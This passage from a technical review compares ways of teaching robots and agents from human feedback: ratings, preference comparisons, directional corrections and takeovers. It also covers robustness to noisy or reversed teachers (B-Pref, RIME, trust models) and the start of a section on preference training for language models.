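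## How ratings, comparisons, corrections and takeovers compare

PPMP and similar methods combine a person's signals with a reward, but the designer must still choose which signal to ask for. That choice affects what the teacher must know, how much the program learns from each answer and how much harm a mistake does. The table lists the usual arrangements.

| | Rating | Preference comparison | "More" or "less" | Takeover |
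|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the person must see | The latest behaviour | Two recorded clips | The action or its effect | The whole situation, live |
| What the person must know | Whether it was good | Which clip is better | Which way the action should change | How to do the task from here |
| When the signal arrives | Up to a second after the action | Minutes or hours later | Up to a second after the action | While the robot is acting |
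| What it teaches | A model of approval, or the policy | A reward | The policy, or what to explore | The policy, and in some methods also action values |
| What else the program needs | Nothing in TAMER | A lot of practice, usually in a simulator | Nothing in corrective COACH, an environment reward in PPMP | Nothing for copying, a success signal for reinforcement learning |
| How an error does harm | It makes a bad action more likely | It distorts the reward, and the agent exploits the distortion | It moves the action the wrong way in similar states | The agent copies a bad action |

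### How much one answer can tell

If the pendulum's torque range is divided into 16 equal parts, each 0.25 wide, the agent can find the part containing the best torque for a given state from four answers of "more" or "less", provided the teacher makes no errors. The agent first tries a torque of 0, and the answer rules out eight parts. Each later answer halves the number left.

A teacher who can only say "right" or "wrong" rules out one part with each "wrong", so the search takes up to 15 answers, and 8.4 on average. In information theory, one bit is the information in the answer to a question with two equally likely outcomes. The first "more" or "less" gives one bit, but the first "right" or "wrong" gives only 0.34 because "wrong" was already the likely answer.

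The gap grows with the number of action dimensions. If steering, acceleration and brake are each divided into 16 parts, there are 4,096 combinations. Four rounds of corrections, with three signals in each round, still find the right one, while rating whole actions "right" or "wrong" may take 4,095 answers.

Comparisons need fewer answers. If results get worse steadily and equally fast on both sides of the best torque, a person who prefers a torque of 1 to a torque of −1 shows that the best torque is above 0. Four comparisons like this are enough for the pendulum. The three-dimensional case needs at least 12, because a comparison gives at most one bit of information, however many dimensions it covers. Ratings can need almost as few answers if people judge each attempt against the one before, as some of the dog trainers did, so 15 answers is a worst case for ratings.

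Errors reduce all these figures. If a share p of the answers is wrong at random, a two-way answer carries at most

1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. That is 0.53 at an error rate of 10%, 0.28 at 20% and zero at 50%. Finding one part in 16 with near certainty then takes an average of at least 7.5 answers at 10% and about 14 at 20%. The first "right" or "wrong" falls from 0.34 bits to 0.14 at a 10% error rate, so errors hurt it more.

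If 10% of the signals were wrong, a program that halved the range and never went back would end up in the wrong part 34% of the time. Corrective COACH avoids this by moving in steps, which later signals can reverse.

### When "more" has no clear meaning

The halving argument assumes that the person knows what increasing or decreasing the action will do. Many robot arms have seven joints, and more torque at the elbow may raise the hand in one pose and lower it in another. It can help to let the person correct the hand's movement instead, as Celemin did with the pendulum's weight, but someone must then work out how the joints move the hand.

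Correcting an action with "more" or "less" also assumes that there is a single best value. When a robot is heading straight for a pillar, steering left and steering right may both be fine, so both corrections are right. If two teachers choose different sides, their corrections can cancel out and leave the robot heading for the pillar. A comparison between two routes doesn't have this problem.

Corrections such as "more" or "less" don't work for individual words, because words have no order from low to high. A person can ask a language model for a shorter or more polite answer, but that request describes the whole answer, and the model still has to work out which words to change.

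### Pointing and steering against rating

Letting players point at objects had roughly halved the number of attempts needed to teach Sophie to bake. In 2011, Halit Bener Suay and Sonia Chernova tried the same guidance on a real robot to test whether it helps more when the task is larger (described in Suay's 2016 thesis). A Nao, a small humanoid robot, sat at a table and sorted magnetic objects into two cups. The robot had eleven actions, and clicking one of five regions of the screen limited its next choice to between two and five of them. The small version of the task had 360 possible states, while the large version had 6,480 because it described the objects in more detail.

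| Average of three runs | Small task, rewards only | Small task, with guidance | Large task, rewards only | Large task, with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training time (minutes) | 18 | 14 | 55 | 31 |
| Actions | 135 | 82 | 367 | 201 |
| Different states visited | 22 | 11 | 69 | 43 |

Guidance cut training time by 22% on the small task and 44% on the large one. (The thesis text gives 28% for the small task, which doesn't match its table.) The reduction in actions rose only from 39% to 45%, and the reduction in states visited fell from about half to 38%. Suay was the only teacher and followed a fixed schedule, so the experiment is weak evidence that guidance becomes more valuable as tasks grow.

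Schiavi and colleagues compared directional hints with ratings more directly in CueLearner. In simulated billiards, the agent chose the direction of each shot, and in a navigation task, a four-legged robot chose which way to walk to reach a goal 5 to 15 metres away. The hints were "clockwise" and "counterclockwise", and a neural network learned from them to predict how an action should turn. In every second attempt, the program applied this prediction repeatedly until the action hardly changed, and in the others the agent explored alone.

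| Signal | Labels needed in billiards | Labels needed in navigation |
|---|---|---|
| Directional hints | 500 to 1,000, which cut training by about a third | 350 to 500 |
| Ratings | Five times as many for the same gain | Almost ten times as many |
| Demonstrated actions | About as many as hints | 50 to 100 |

The information argument explains part of this. In billiards, a shot was rated good if it was within 5° of the right direction. If the rated shots were random, only one in 36 would be rated good and each rating would carry 0.18 bits, which fits the fivefold difference. In navigation the tolerance was 20°, so the same calculation predicts a factor of two, but the observed factor was ten. Demonstrations needed so few labels there because simply heading for the goal worked well.

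Programs gave all the labels in these comparisons. In a separate trial, the researchers labelled 500 actions themselves in less than 40 minutes, or just under five seconds each, about as long as Christiano's raters took to compare two clips. The policy trained on the researchers' labels steered a real robot through obstacle courses with few collisions.

Schiavi and colleagues also used hints to adjust policies that were already trained. About 500 hints taught the robot to pass obstacles on a preferred side in 96% of cases, up from 48%, without reducing its success rate. After a simulated sensor fault had lowered success from 93% to 72%, 500 hints raised it to 82%. In a very different building, however, hints made performance worse. When the program could turn an action by any angle, success fell from 68% to 61% and collisions rose from 4% to 21%. A route planner that could make equally large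 changes reached 93%, so good corrections existed, but the network had not learned them. Directional hints seem better suited to small adjustments than to replacing a whole strategy.

### Does a finer scale help?

A rating can carry more than one bit if the scale has more than two steps. *From "Thumbs Up" to "10 out of 10"* (Yu, Aronson and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people use the extra steps consistently. Ninety online workers watched 200 three-second clips of a robot trying to press a button. Half the workers rated each clip "good" or "bad", and the other half scored it from 0 to 10. The second hundred clips were the same as the first, but the workers weren't told this.

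| How the workers answered | Share of clips that got a matching answer the second time |
|---|---|
| "Good" or "bad" | 76.3% |
| Score, exact match | 25.2% |
| Score, within one point | 58.2% |
| Score, within two points | 77.7% |

Yu and colleagues conclude that scores are about as consistent as two-way ratings if small differences count as agreement. That tolerance is generous, since random scores would fall within two points of each other 40% of the time. But random "good" and "bad" answers would match at least half the time, so the two-way figure isn't impressive either. If every clip had one correct label and workers made independent mistakes at a constant rate, 76.3% agreement would imply an error rate of about 14%. By the formula above, each answer would then provide at most 0.42 bits of information.

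Some of the disagreement was systematic. Of the 45 people who answered "good" or "bad", 23 became more lenient the second time and 10 became stricter. The answers of a typical person in this group also differed significantly from those of 58% of the others. Among people who gave scores, the figure was 84%.

Giving scores took no longer than giving two-way ratings, and scores matched the quantities that TAMER, Advise and convergent COACH try to learn about equally well. Yu and colleagues then wrote a program that splits each person's scores into a high and a low group and gives more weight to scores that clearly belong to one group. On a scale from −50 to 14, TAMER agents trained on these adjusted scores earned 4.2 points more than agents trained on two-way ratings, while agents trained on unadjusted scores earned about a point less. The finer scale is therefore useful once the program adjusts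 for how each person uses it. The researchers did not test "more" and "less", and someone who grows stricter about what counts as good may still give the same answer about which way the arm should move.

### Six kinds of feedback from a program

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) compared more types of feedback than the other studies here, but the feedback came from a program instead of people. The program generated ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions, and preferences between descriptions for ten simulated tasks. Each description gave a score to a group of similar states and actions. For each type of feedback, the researchers trained a reward model on 10,000 examples and then used that model to train an agent.

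Descriptions and preferences between descriptions usually produced the best agents and were less sensitive to added noise. Demonstrations did best on a swimming task. Comparisons, the usual choice for this kind of training, had no general advantage. Averaging the reward models for all six feedback types matched the best single type on one running task but did no better than the average type on a walking task.

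A reward model could also be inaccurate and still useful. On a simulated humanoid task, agents came close to expert performance even though their reward models correlated poorly with the true reward. How closely a learned reward matches the true one is therefore a poor basis for ranking types of feedback.

These results provide little evidence about binary correction, because each "correction" was a complete replacement for up to 50 steps of behaviour, taken from an expert program. Each feedback type also had the same number of examples, which ignores the effort involved, since a person can rate a clip much faster than perform a better version. The descriptions, which did so well, came from averages of the true reward, and Metz and colleagues acknowledge that they would be hard to collect from people.

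### Taking over the controls

Takeovers are the strongest alternative to binary corrections, because one takeover shows both the size and the direction of the change for many steps in a row. The approach goes back to DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), which Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell published in 2011. If a car trained to copy demonstrations drifts towards the edge of the road, it reaches states that no good driver demonstrated, so it makes larger mistakes there. DAgger lets the learner drive, asks an expert for the right action in the states it reaches, adds the answers to the training data and repeats. In HG-DAgger, a version from 2019, the person decides when to take the controls.

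*Correct Me if I am Wrong* (Chisari, Welschehold and colleagues, 2021) compared such methods by having ten participants teach a simulated robot arm four tasks, such as unplugging a charger. Every method started with ten demonstrations. The paper's own method, CEILing, lets the teacher adjust the movement with a remote controller and mark stretches of behaviour as bad. The program ignores the bad stretches, copies the good ones, and gives corrected steps extra weight because they are rarer. If the teacher corrected 15% of the steps, each corrected step would count about 5.7 times as much as an uncorrected one.

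| Method | What the program copies | Average success over four tasks | Average training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only (10) | The demonstrations | 38% | none |
| Ratings only | Steps marked good | 49% | 25 minutes |
| HG-DAgger | Corrected steps | 74% | 21 minutes |
| Intervention Weighted Regression | All steps, with extra weight on corrected ones | 87% | 19 minutes |
| CEILing | Corrected and good steps | 94% | 19 minutes |

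Ratings did worst of the four interactive methods overall, though they beat HG-DAgger 81% to 71% on the easiest task, closing a microwave. The comparison put ratings at a disadvantage because the program only discarded bad steps, whereas convergent COACH would have made those actions less likely. CEILing's lead over the method that copied everything suggests that ratings and corrections work well together. All ten participants said the ratings were useful because they could sometimes see that the robot was wrong but could not fix it. On a real robot, CEILing reached 83% to 95% success after 42 to 61 minutes.

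All these methods imitate the person. RLIF, which Jianlan Luo and others introduced in 2023, instead treats the person's decision to step in as a low rating of what the robot was doing, and uses reinforcement learning to teach the robot to avoid situations where people step in.

HIL-SERL, which Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) describe in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, combines takeovers with a reward for success. The operator first spends about five minutes recording examples of success and failure, and a program learns to tell the two apart using camera images. The operator then gives 20 to 30 demonstrations. The robot then practises, and the operator takes over when it gets stuck, often at first and less as it improves. Each training sample is half human data and half data from the robot's practice, so the robot can learn to do better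 than the operator.

The robots reached 100% success on every task, including inserting memory cards and assembling furniture. Most tasks took 1 to 2.5 hours of training, and fitting a timing belt took six. Robots trained by imitation learning, with a similar number of takeovers in most tasks, averaged 49.7% success and took 9.6 seconds per attempt, compared with 5.4 for reinforcement learning. With 200 demonstrations but no takeovers, the reinforcement learning method succeeded 48% of the time on memory cards and never on a car dashboard.

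It still reached 100% success at flipping an object in a pan, a task for which the researchers considered takeovers impractical. They also avoided takeovers for whipping a block out of a Jenga tower, because the motion is too fast. Takeovers require a person who can control the robot well enough in real time. Binary corrections can work without that skill. Celemin's participants used them to teach an agent to balance a pendulum that they couldn't balance themselves.

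Even a skilful takeover can distort what the program learns. If the robot drops a plug and the operator picks it up and inserts it, the attempt succeeds, and the critic may give some of the credit to the drop. Luo and colleagues therefore advise operators to avoid repeated long takeovers that complete the task.

*ReF-HIL* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by lowering the value of up to ten robot actions that came just before each takeover. It also learns which actions resemble the human ones and lets the robot choose freely among them. Luo, Wang and colleagues compared the method with earlier ones on a real robot arm.

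| Task | HG-DAgger | HIL-SERL | ReF-HIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a T-shaped block into place | 86.7% | 16.7% | 100% |
| Unscrewing a cap | 76.7% | 1.7% | 100% |
| Fitting a gear | 38.3% | 6.7% | 95% |
| Inserting a plug | 5% | 0% | 91.7% |
| Routing two cables | 5% | 0% | 95% |

ReF-HIL first reached 90% success after 18 to 63 minutes of practice. HIL-SERL did worse than HG-DAgger on every task, and its low scores are surprising after its perfect results in 2024. One likely reason is limited practice time, since HIL-SERL had needed more than an hour for most of its original tasks. The ReF-HIL researchers also had to adapt it to their robot. The table therefore shows how quickly the methods learned in one laboratory and does not overturn the earlier results.

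Another ReF-HIL experiment supports treating human actions as approximate. When the robot had to stay close to one reference action learned from people, it succeeded in 45% of cable-routing attempts after about 70 minutes, compared with 90% when it could choose within the wider region. On the gear task, though, removing the region raised success from 95% to 100%.

Researchers have since used takeovers to train larger systems. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) cites several projects that use them to fine-tune vision-language-action models, large neural networks that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. It objects that such methods apply reinforcement learning to the entire task, including parts that might not need it.

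None of these takeover experiments included "more" and "less" feedback, so it is unclear how much success a designer gives up by asking for that easier signal instead of takeovers.

### One formula for every signal

In 2020 Hong Jun Jeon, Smitha Milli and Anca Dragan proposed *reward-rational choice*, a way to describe all these signals with one formula. The person chooses from a set of options, and each option stands for some behaviour of the robot. Better behaviour is more likely to be chosen, but not certain. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, give the rule as

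P(c) ∝ exp(β r(ψ(c)))

Here c is the option, ψ(c) is the behaviour it stands for and r is the total reward of that behaviour. β measures the person's reliability. At β = 0 the choice is random, and mistakes become rarer as β grows. At β = 1 the formula is the Bradley-Terry formula that preference methods use. Raising β from 1 to 2 increases the chance of picking the better of two clips with total rewards of 3 and 2 from 73% to 88%.

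| Signal | The options |
|---|---|
| Comparison | Clip 1 or clip 2 |
| Demonstration | Every action available at each step |
| Emergency stop | Let the robot continue, or freeze it where it is |
| Correction | The robot's path or an improved one |

The program can then combine different signals to infer one reward, and compare how much it learns from each. Larian and colleagues describe a reward as a set of weights on features, so each choice by an error-free teacher rules out some possible weights. With five answers of one type, demonstrations ruled out the most, because a demonstrated action has to be at least as good as every alternative. With unlimited answers, comparisons ruled out the most, because they can rank any two paths, while corrections and demonstrations compare only paths with the same starting point. These rankings depend on which questions the program asks. In a simulated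 maze with lava, randomly chosen comparisons were less useful than emergency stops, because two random paths rarely differed in how much lava they touched.

Binary corrections fit this scheme badly because the formula needs each option to stand for a definite behaviour. "More" could mean a torque of 0.6 or 2, and each would lead to a different swing. Larian and colleagues, like Metz and colleagues, avoid this problem by defining a correction as a complete improved path. To use "more", a program would have to assume a step size and predict what the robot would do afterwards. It would then learn only a reward, as preference methods do, so the correction would not change the action immediately.

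The formula also assumes that people err most when the options are nearly equal. Suppose a torque of 1.5 is worth 40 points more than 0.5, and β is 0.05. The person then chooses correctly 88% of the time, but only 51% of the time if the difference is 1 point. This is plausible for someone judging by eye, but wrong for someone who has misunderstood the axis and presses "more" whenever the rod needs a stronger clockwise push. That person errs most consistently when the options differ most, so no positive value of β describes them.

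## Learning from teachers who make mistakes, 2021 to 2026

When a program stands in for the human teacher, researchers have to decide what mistakes it makes. In tests of preference methods, they usually had it make none or give a fixed share of wrong answers at random. PEBBLE's developers, joined by Anca Dragan, wanted a program that behaved more like real people. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) introduced a set of simulated teachers that make mistakes, as a standard test for methods that learn from comparisons.

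### Five faulty teachers

The perfect teacher adds up the true reward in each clip and picks the clip with the higher total. Each faulty teacher changes one part of that rule.

| Teacher | Rule | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Stochastic | Chooses by the Bradley-Terry formula, so close calls are almost random | β = 1 |
| Myopic | Multiplies each step's reward by γ once for every step that follows it in the clip | γ = 0.9 |
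| Skip | Gives no answer if both totals are below a threshold | A tenth of what the agent currently earns in an average clip |
| Equal | Calls a tie if the totals differ by less than a threshold | The same threshold |
| Mistake | Gives the wrong answer at random | 10% of answers |

The stochastic teacher picks the better clip 62% of the time if the clips' total rewards differ by 0.5, and 99% of the time if they differ by 5. Its error rate therefore depends on which pairs of clips the program gives it. For the myopic teacher, the last ten steps of a 50-step clip carry 65% of the weight, so the first few steps barely affect its choice.

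Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE and an updated version of Christiano's method with these teachers. Both methods usually learned well from the perfect, skip and equal teachers, but often did badly with the stochastic and mistake teachers. They had trouble with the stochastic teacher even though both fit their reward models with the formula this teacher follows, because the formula cannot restore the information lost when the teacher chooses almost at random between options of similar quality.

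Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024) report PEBBLE's results with all of these teachers except the stochastic one in *RIME*. The first two tasks are walking on two legs and walking on four, each with a maximum score of 1,000. The other two are robot-arm tasks, scored by success rate.

| Teacher | Walker | Quadruped | Button press | Hammer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 877 | 620 | 100% | 37% |
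| Equal | 931 | 743 | 100% | 53% |
| Skip | 904 | 776 | 100% | 55% |
| Myopic | 763 | 623 | 99.8% | 48% |
| Mistake, 10% wrong | 749 | not given | 93% | not given |
| Mistake, 30% wrong | 431 | 125 | 22% | 9% |

Ties and skipped questions did no harm and may have helped, although the Hammer and Quadruped results varied too much between runs for small differences to mean much. When two clips are nearly equal, a tie is a more accurate label than a forced choice, which trains the reward model to score one clip higher, so it makes sense to let people decline to choose. The myopic teacher also did little damage, probably because walking looks much the same at the end of a clip as at the beginning.

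Wrong answers were far more harmful. At a 30% error rate, PEBBLE scored half as much on Walker as it did with a perfect teacher, even though the agents received at least twice as many answers as at 10%. Lee and colleagues also tested a version of Christiano's safeguard, which assumes that a tenth of answers are random. It made hardly any difference with a teacher who was wrong 10% of the time. The safeguard makes the model less confident in every answer but does not identify the wrong ones.

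### Why random errors are the easy case

Suppose the right signal is +1 and the teacher sends −1 by mistake with probability e, regardless of the situation. (In Advise, the consistency C is 1 − e.) The average signal is then

(1 − e) × (+1) + e × (−1) = 1 − 2e

At an error rate of 20%, the average is 0.6. The signal is weaker, but it still points in the right direction as long as the error rate is below 50%. If several people answer the same question and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote removes many of the errors.

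| Error rate | Average signal | Majority of three is right | Majority of five is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 97.2% | 99.1% |
| 20% | 0.6 | 89.6% | 94.2% |
| 30% | 0.4 | 78.4% | 83.7% |
| 40% | 0.2 | 64.8% | 68.3% |

These figures no longer hold when people make the same mistakes. If 10% of the questions mislead everyone, perhaps because the camera angle hides a robot's foot, and people err independently on 11% of the rest, each person is still wrong 20% of the time. But a majority of five is right only 89% of the time, and adding more people cannot raise that above 90%.

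Errors that depend on the situation are worse still. A teacher in a pendulum task may understand "more" as "push harder" and get the direction backwards when the torque is negative. If that situation accounts for a fifth of the corrections, and the teacher is wrong 80% of the time there and 5% of the time elsewhere, the overall error rate is again 20%. With five such labels for each decision, the majority is almost always right elsewhere, but it is wrong 94% of the time when the torque is negative, so the agent learns the wrong action there. Overall accuracy rises only from 80% to 81%.

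PEBBLE performed poorly even when the teacher's errors were independent, because the teacher compares each pair of clips only once. Without repeat answers to correct a mistake, the reward model has to average out errors across similar pairs. A neural network trained on few answers can instead memorise the wrong ones, and the agent then optimises a false reward.

### Filtering suspect answers

RIME, the method that Cheng and colleagues built on PEBBLE, tries to find the wrong answers. It relies on the tendency of neural networks to learn general patterns before they memorise exceptions. If the reward model has grasped the pattern, an answer that surprises it is more likely to be a mistake. The measure of surprise is the usual penalty, −ln P, where P is the probability that the model gave to the teacher's answer. At each update the program sorts the answers:

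1. If the penalty is below a threshold, the program trains the model on the answer as given.
2. If the penalty is above 6.9, which means that P was below 0.001, the program reverses the answer and trains on the reversed version.
3. The program leaves out anything in between.

The lower threshold depends on how well the model fits the answers already treated as correct. If it gives each of them a probability of at least 90%, it would give the opposite of a correct answer at most 10%, which means a penalty of at least 2.3. RIME adds a margin to this figure because the agent keeps finding new behaviour that the model has not learned to evaluate, and the margin shrinks during training.

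The filter's accuracy depends on the reward model, which starts out random. RIME therefore first trains the reward model to predict PEBBLE's built-in exploration reward, which gives it some information about the task's states. On Walker with 30% wrong answers, the full method scored 741, while the filter without this pretraining scored 457, hardly better than PEBBLE.

| Method, with 30% wrong answers | Walker | Quadruped | Button press | Hammer |
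|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 431 | 125 | 22% | 9% |
| PEBBLE, less confident in every answer | 425 | 117 | 28% | 4% |
| PEBBLE, dropping the most surprising answers | 572 | 295 | 74% | 38% |
| RIME | 741 | 301 | 80% | 59% |

The third method drops a growing share of the answers, up to 30%, which is the true error rate. A designer would not normally know that rate. RIME did at least as well without using it, though its lead on Quadruped is negligible.

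Even with filtering, more errors meant lower scores. With 500 answers on Walker, RIME scored 909 at a 10% error rate, 806 at 20% and 493 at 30%. With 1,000 answers, its score at 30% rose to 741. The Hammer result in the table used 80,000 answers, which would take a person about 89 hours at four seconds each.

CANDERE-COACH applies filtering to "good" and "bad" signals instead of comparisons. Its agents learned successfully with up to 40% of the feedback wrong.

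### Errors that follow a pattern

Both filters look for answers that stand out. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026), by two of CANDERE-COACH's developers and a colleague, tested what happens when wrong answers don't stand out. The researchers made the probability of an error depend on the clips being compared. A teacher might confuse two clips that look alike, or misjudge a pair in which one robot uses much larger torques than the other. They ran RIME on three walking and running tasks with error rates from 10% to 40%. These are its average scores when 30% of the answers were wrong.

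| Where the errors fall | Walker | Cheetah | Quadruped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere, at random | 363 | 473 | 313 |
| Pairs of similar clips | 517 | 381 | 214 |
| Pairs with very different torques | 625 | 440 | 216 |
| Pairs that the reward model is least sure about | 498 | 182 | 195 |
| Similar clips that the model is also unsure about | 369 | 295 | 156 |

Patterned errors lowered scores more than random ones on Cheetah and Quadruped, but most of them lowered scores less on Walker. At a 10% error rate, the patterned errors led to lower scores in 20 of 24 comparisons. Each figure comes from only five runs, which often differed by more than 100 points, so the general tendency is better supported than any single row. RIME's score of 363 with random errors on Walker is less than half of what Cheng and colleagues reported at that error rate, so it is safer to compare scores within this table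 than across the two studies.

RIME's filter misses errors about pairs the reward model is uncertain about. When the model gives each clip a 50% chance of being preferred, the right and wrong answers both have a penalty of 0.69, so RIME accepts whichever the teacher gives. On Cheetah, with 40% of the answers wrong, errors about similar and uncertain pairs reduced the average score to 0.04, compared with 309 when the errors were random.

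Large torques are a more noticeable pattern, which Li and colleagues suspect RIME can learn to recognise. Another reason mistakes about similar clips may do little harm is that choosing the wrong clip distorts the reward only slightly when the two are worth almost the same.

The researchers also compared RIME with PEBBLE and two of its relatives, none of which filters out errors. RIME was not the best method in 94% of the cases on Cheetah, 63% on Walker and 56% on Quadruped. A filter built for random errors can therefore be worse than no filter, because it may discard or reverse correct answers that contradict a model already skewed by wrong ones.

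Another of their experiments shows that a teacher's error rate alone is a poor guide to how well agents learn from it. They used Qwen 2.5 VL, a family of AI models that interpret images and text, to teach agents cart pole by comparing pictures. The smallest model was wrong 45.8% of the time, yet agents that learned from it scored −201, where 0 is best. Agents whose teacher made the same share of errors at random scored −2,237. Most of the model's mistakes came from comparing nearly identical pictures. On a harder task, pushing a ball into a goal with a robot arm, none of the models taught the agent successfully.

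### Several teachers, some of them wrong

If several people teach the same agent, the program can also ask whom to believe. Guo, Norman and Gerding (2022), in *MTIRL*, describe a system that combines "good" and "bad" judgements from many trainers and estimates how far to trust each one. With no other information about a trainer, its estimate is

trust = (α + 1) / (α + β + 2)

where α is the accumulated evidence that the trainer was right and β the evidence that the trainer was wrong. A newcomer starts at 0.5. Eight units of evidence for and two against give a trust of 0.75.

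Suppose one trainer with a trust of 0.9 says "good" and two with a trust of 0.6 say "bad". A majority vote gives "bad", and so does a vote weighted by trust, with 1.2 against 0.9. But if trust is the probability of being right and mistakes are independent, the two possibilities compare as

good: 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144

bad: 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036

and "good" has a probability of 80%. The system relies mainly on the weighted vote at first, when its trust estimates are poor, and shifts towards this calculation as evidence accumulates.

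The program has no correct answer to check against, so it uses its own conclusion to update its trust in the trainers. The size of the update is the gap between the two probabilities, here 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The trainer who said "good" gains 0.6 units of favourable evidence and the others gain 0.6 units of unfavourable evidence. If the agent repeats the same action in the same state, the program requests feedback again with probability 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, so it rechecks its least certain conclusions most often.

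Guo and colleagues tested the combined method on 1,000 two-answer questions with 50 simulated trainers, each of whom answered a tenth of the questions. It was more accurate than a majority vote, a weighted vote or the probability calculation alone. In a simple grid world, asking again about doubtful cases also brought the agent's policy closer to the best one. The method assumes that more than half of the trainers do better than chance. If most of them share a misconception, the program will rate them as more reliable because they agree, and rate the trainer who is right as less reliable.

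A teacher who is nearly always wrong is as informative as one who is nearly always right, provided that the program knows it. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, by Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), uses this fact. Its method gives each teacher k a trust value αₖ that can be negative:

P(teacher k prefers clip 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−αₖ(R₁ − R₂)))

If clip 1 is worth one point more than clip 2, a teacher with a trust value of α = 1 picks it 73% of the time, one with α = 0 picks it half the time, and one with α = −1 picks it 27% of the time. The program learns the reward and all the trust values together, and the teachers don't have to judge the same clips. α works like the reliability β in reward-rational choice, except that it can also be negative. A negative value can describe a teacher who usually picks the worse clip.

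However, the formula cannot distinguish a good reward from its exact opposite, because its predictions stay the same if every reward and every trust value changes sign. Hosseini and colleagues rely on the majority of teachers to choose between the two. The reward model starts at zero, with equal trust in every teacher, so its first update follows the larger group. In simulations with ten teachers, this method found the right reward about 99% of the time when reliable teachers outnumbered reversed ones. With one reliable teacher and three reversed ones, it learned the opposite reward in all 200 runs.

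They then trained agents on robot tasks with three reliable teachers and one reversed teacher. When the task was to sweep an object into a hole, their method succeeded about 85% of the time and RIME about half as often, while PEBBLE almost never did. RIME was not designed for reversed teachers, and it trailed by less when the fourth teacher answered at random instead.

Reversed teachers could even improve results. With 500 comparisons on Walker, a group of two reliable teachers and three random ones produced a score of 263. Replacing one random teacher with a reversed one raised the score to 533, though the difference had vanished by 3,000 comparisons.

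A single trust value works only for a teacher who is wrong in the same way everywhere. When the simulated teacher reversed only some of its answers, its trust value settled near zero or slightly above, so the program mostly ignored the teacher. The confused pendulum teacher, who is usually right, would end up with positive trust overall and would keep misleading the agent whenever the torque was negative.

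### Wrong, or just different?

Inverting the feedback of a teacher who always disagrees makes sense only if there is one right answer. Hosseini and colleagues warn that their method could override a minority with legitimate preferences. In *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) assume instead that users want different things. Their method, PREC, sorts users into a few groups with similar tastes and learns one reward for each group.

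They tested it with 30 simulated users who labelled single clips "good" or "bad". Each user cared to a different degree about three qualities, such as stability and energy efficiency, and called a clip good if its weighted score S, between 0 and 1, exceeded 0.5. The researchers adapted B-Pref's faults to these labels:

| Fault | Version for single labels | Milder and stronger settings |
|---|---|---|
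| Stochastic | "Good" with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−β(S − 0.5))) | β = 1 and 0.5 |
| Myopic | The score gives more weight to the end of the clip | γ = 0.9 and 0.85 |
| Mistake | The label flips at random | 10% and 20% |
| Skip | The label goes missing at random | 10% and 25% |
| Equal | A score close to 0.5 becomes a half-good label | Within 0.1 and 0.2 |

The program picked one of the five faults at random for every label. The milder setting changed 16% of the labels and the stronger one 28%.

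The adaptation changes what some of the faults mean. A skipped comparison in B-Pref indicates that neither clip was any good, but nothing can be inferred about a clip whose label goes missing at random. The stochastic fault now also affects clips that aren't close calls. Because S − 0.5 is never larger than 0.5, even a perfect clip is rated "good" only 62% of the time in the milder setting, so this user is close to guessing about every clip.

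With 50 to 100 labels per user, PREC's policies generally satisfied users better than a single policy for everyone or a separate model per person. The worst-off 30% of users also benefited. A single model has to reconcile conflicting tastes, while a separate model has too few labels to learn from. The advantage largely persisted when Kim and colleagues added the faults. They could tell faults from differences in taste because they had programmed each user's standard, but a designer who sees two real people disagree has no such standard to check against.

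### How often are real people wrong?

Nearly all of these results come from simulated teachers, which leave out much of how people behave. B-Pref's teachers do not tire or change their standards, and their goal is always the programmed reward. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that perhaps none of these teachers matches a real person, and Cheng and colleagues call for closer study of how real mistakes differ from simulated ones.

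In Cheng and colleagues' one test with people, five students from unrelated subjects who knew nothing about robotics taught the simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. The researchers told them only the goal. Nearly 40% of the students' answers were wrong when judged against a reward function that experts had written for backflips. RIME still learned to do several backflips in a row from 100 of these answers, and did significantly better than PEBBLE.

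Many of those errors probably concerned clips that were about equally bad, as with the image model that taught cart pole. Some may not have been mistakes at all, because a handwritten reward can miss what people care about, as it did when PEBBLE's two-legged robot walked on one leg. Random errors would make the result hard to explain. At an error rate of 40%, each answer would carry at most 0.03 bits of information, and 100 answers about three bits, which seems too little to convey a backflip.

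Other estimates are much lower. Ibarz's raters made mistakes 5% to 10% of the time, and the repeated "good" and "bad" ratings that Yu and colleagues collected imply a rate of about 14%. The three figures measure different things. The last is based on how often people agreed with themselves, so it misses any mistake that someone made both times.

It is also unclear whether simulations make the methods look better or worse than they are. People who give corrections can repeat one that had too little effect, which may have helped Wout's teachers succeed where a faulty program failed. A rater who answers comparisons has less chance to do this because the learning program chooses the questions. But real mistakes probably follow patterns, and RIME often handled patterned mistakes worse than random ones. Data from five students on one task are not enough to show which effect is larger.

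## What large-scale rating of language models showed about people, 2019 to 2026

The largest body of evidence about human raters comes from research on language models. Since 2019, researchers have had people judge the models' answers, sometimes tens of thousands in a single project, and have checked how often the raters agree and what they reward by mistake.

### From clips to answers

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues applied Christiano's method to text in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). Raters saw four ways to continue a passage, or four summaries of an article or a Reddit post, and picked the best. The researchers fitted a reward model to these choices and trained a language model on the predicted reward. For cheerful or vividly descriptive writing, 5,000 choices were enough to train a model that raters preferred to the original at least 86% of the time.

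A reward model is reliable only for text similar to what people have judged. The researchers therefore subtracted a penalty for moving away from the original language model:

R = r − β ln(π / π₀)

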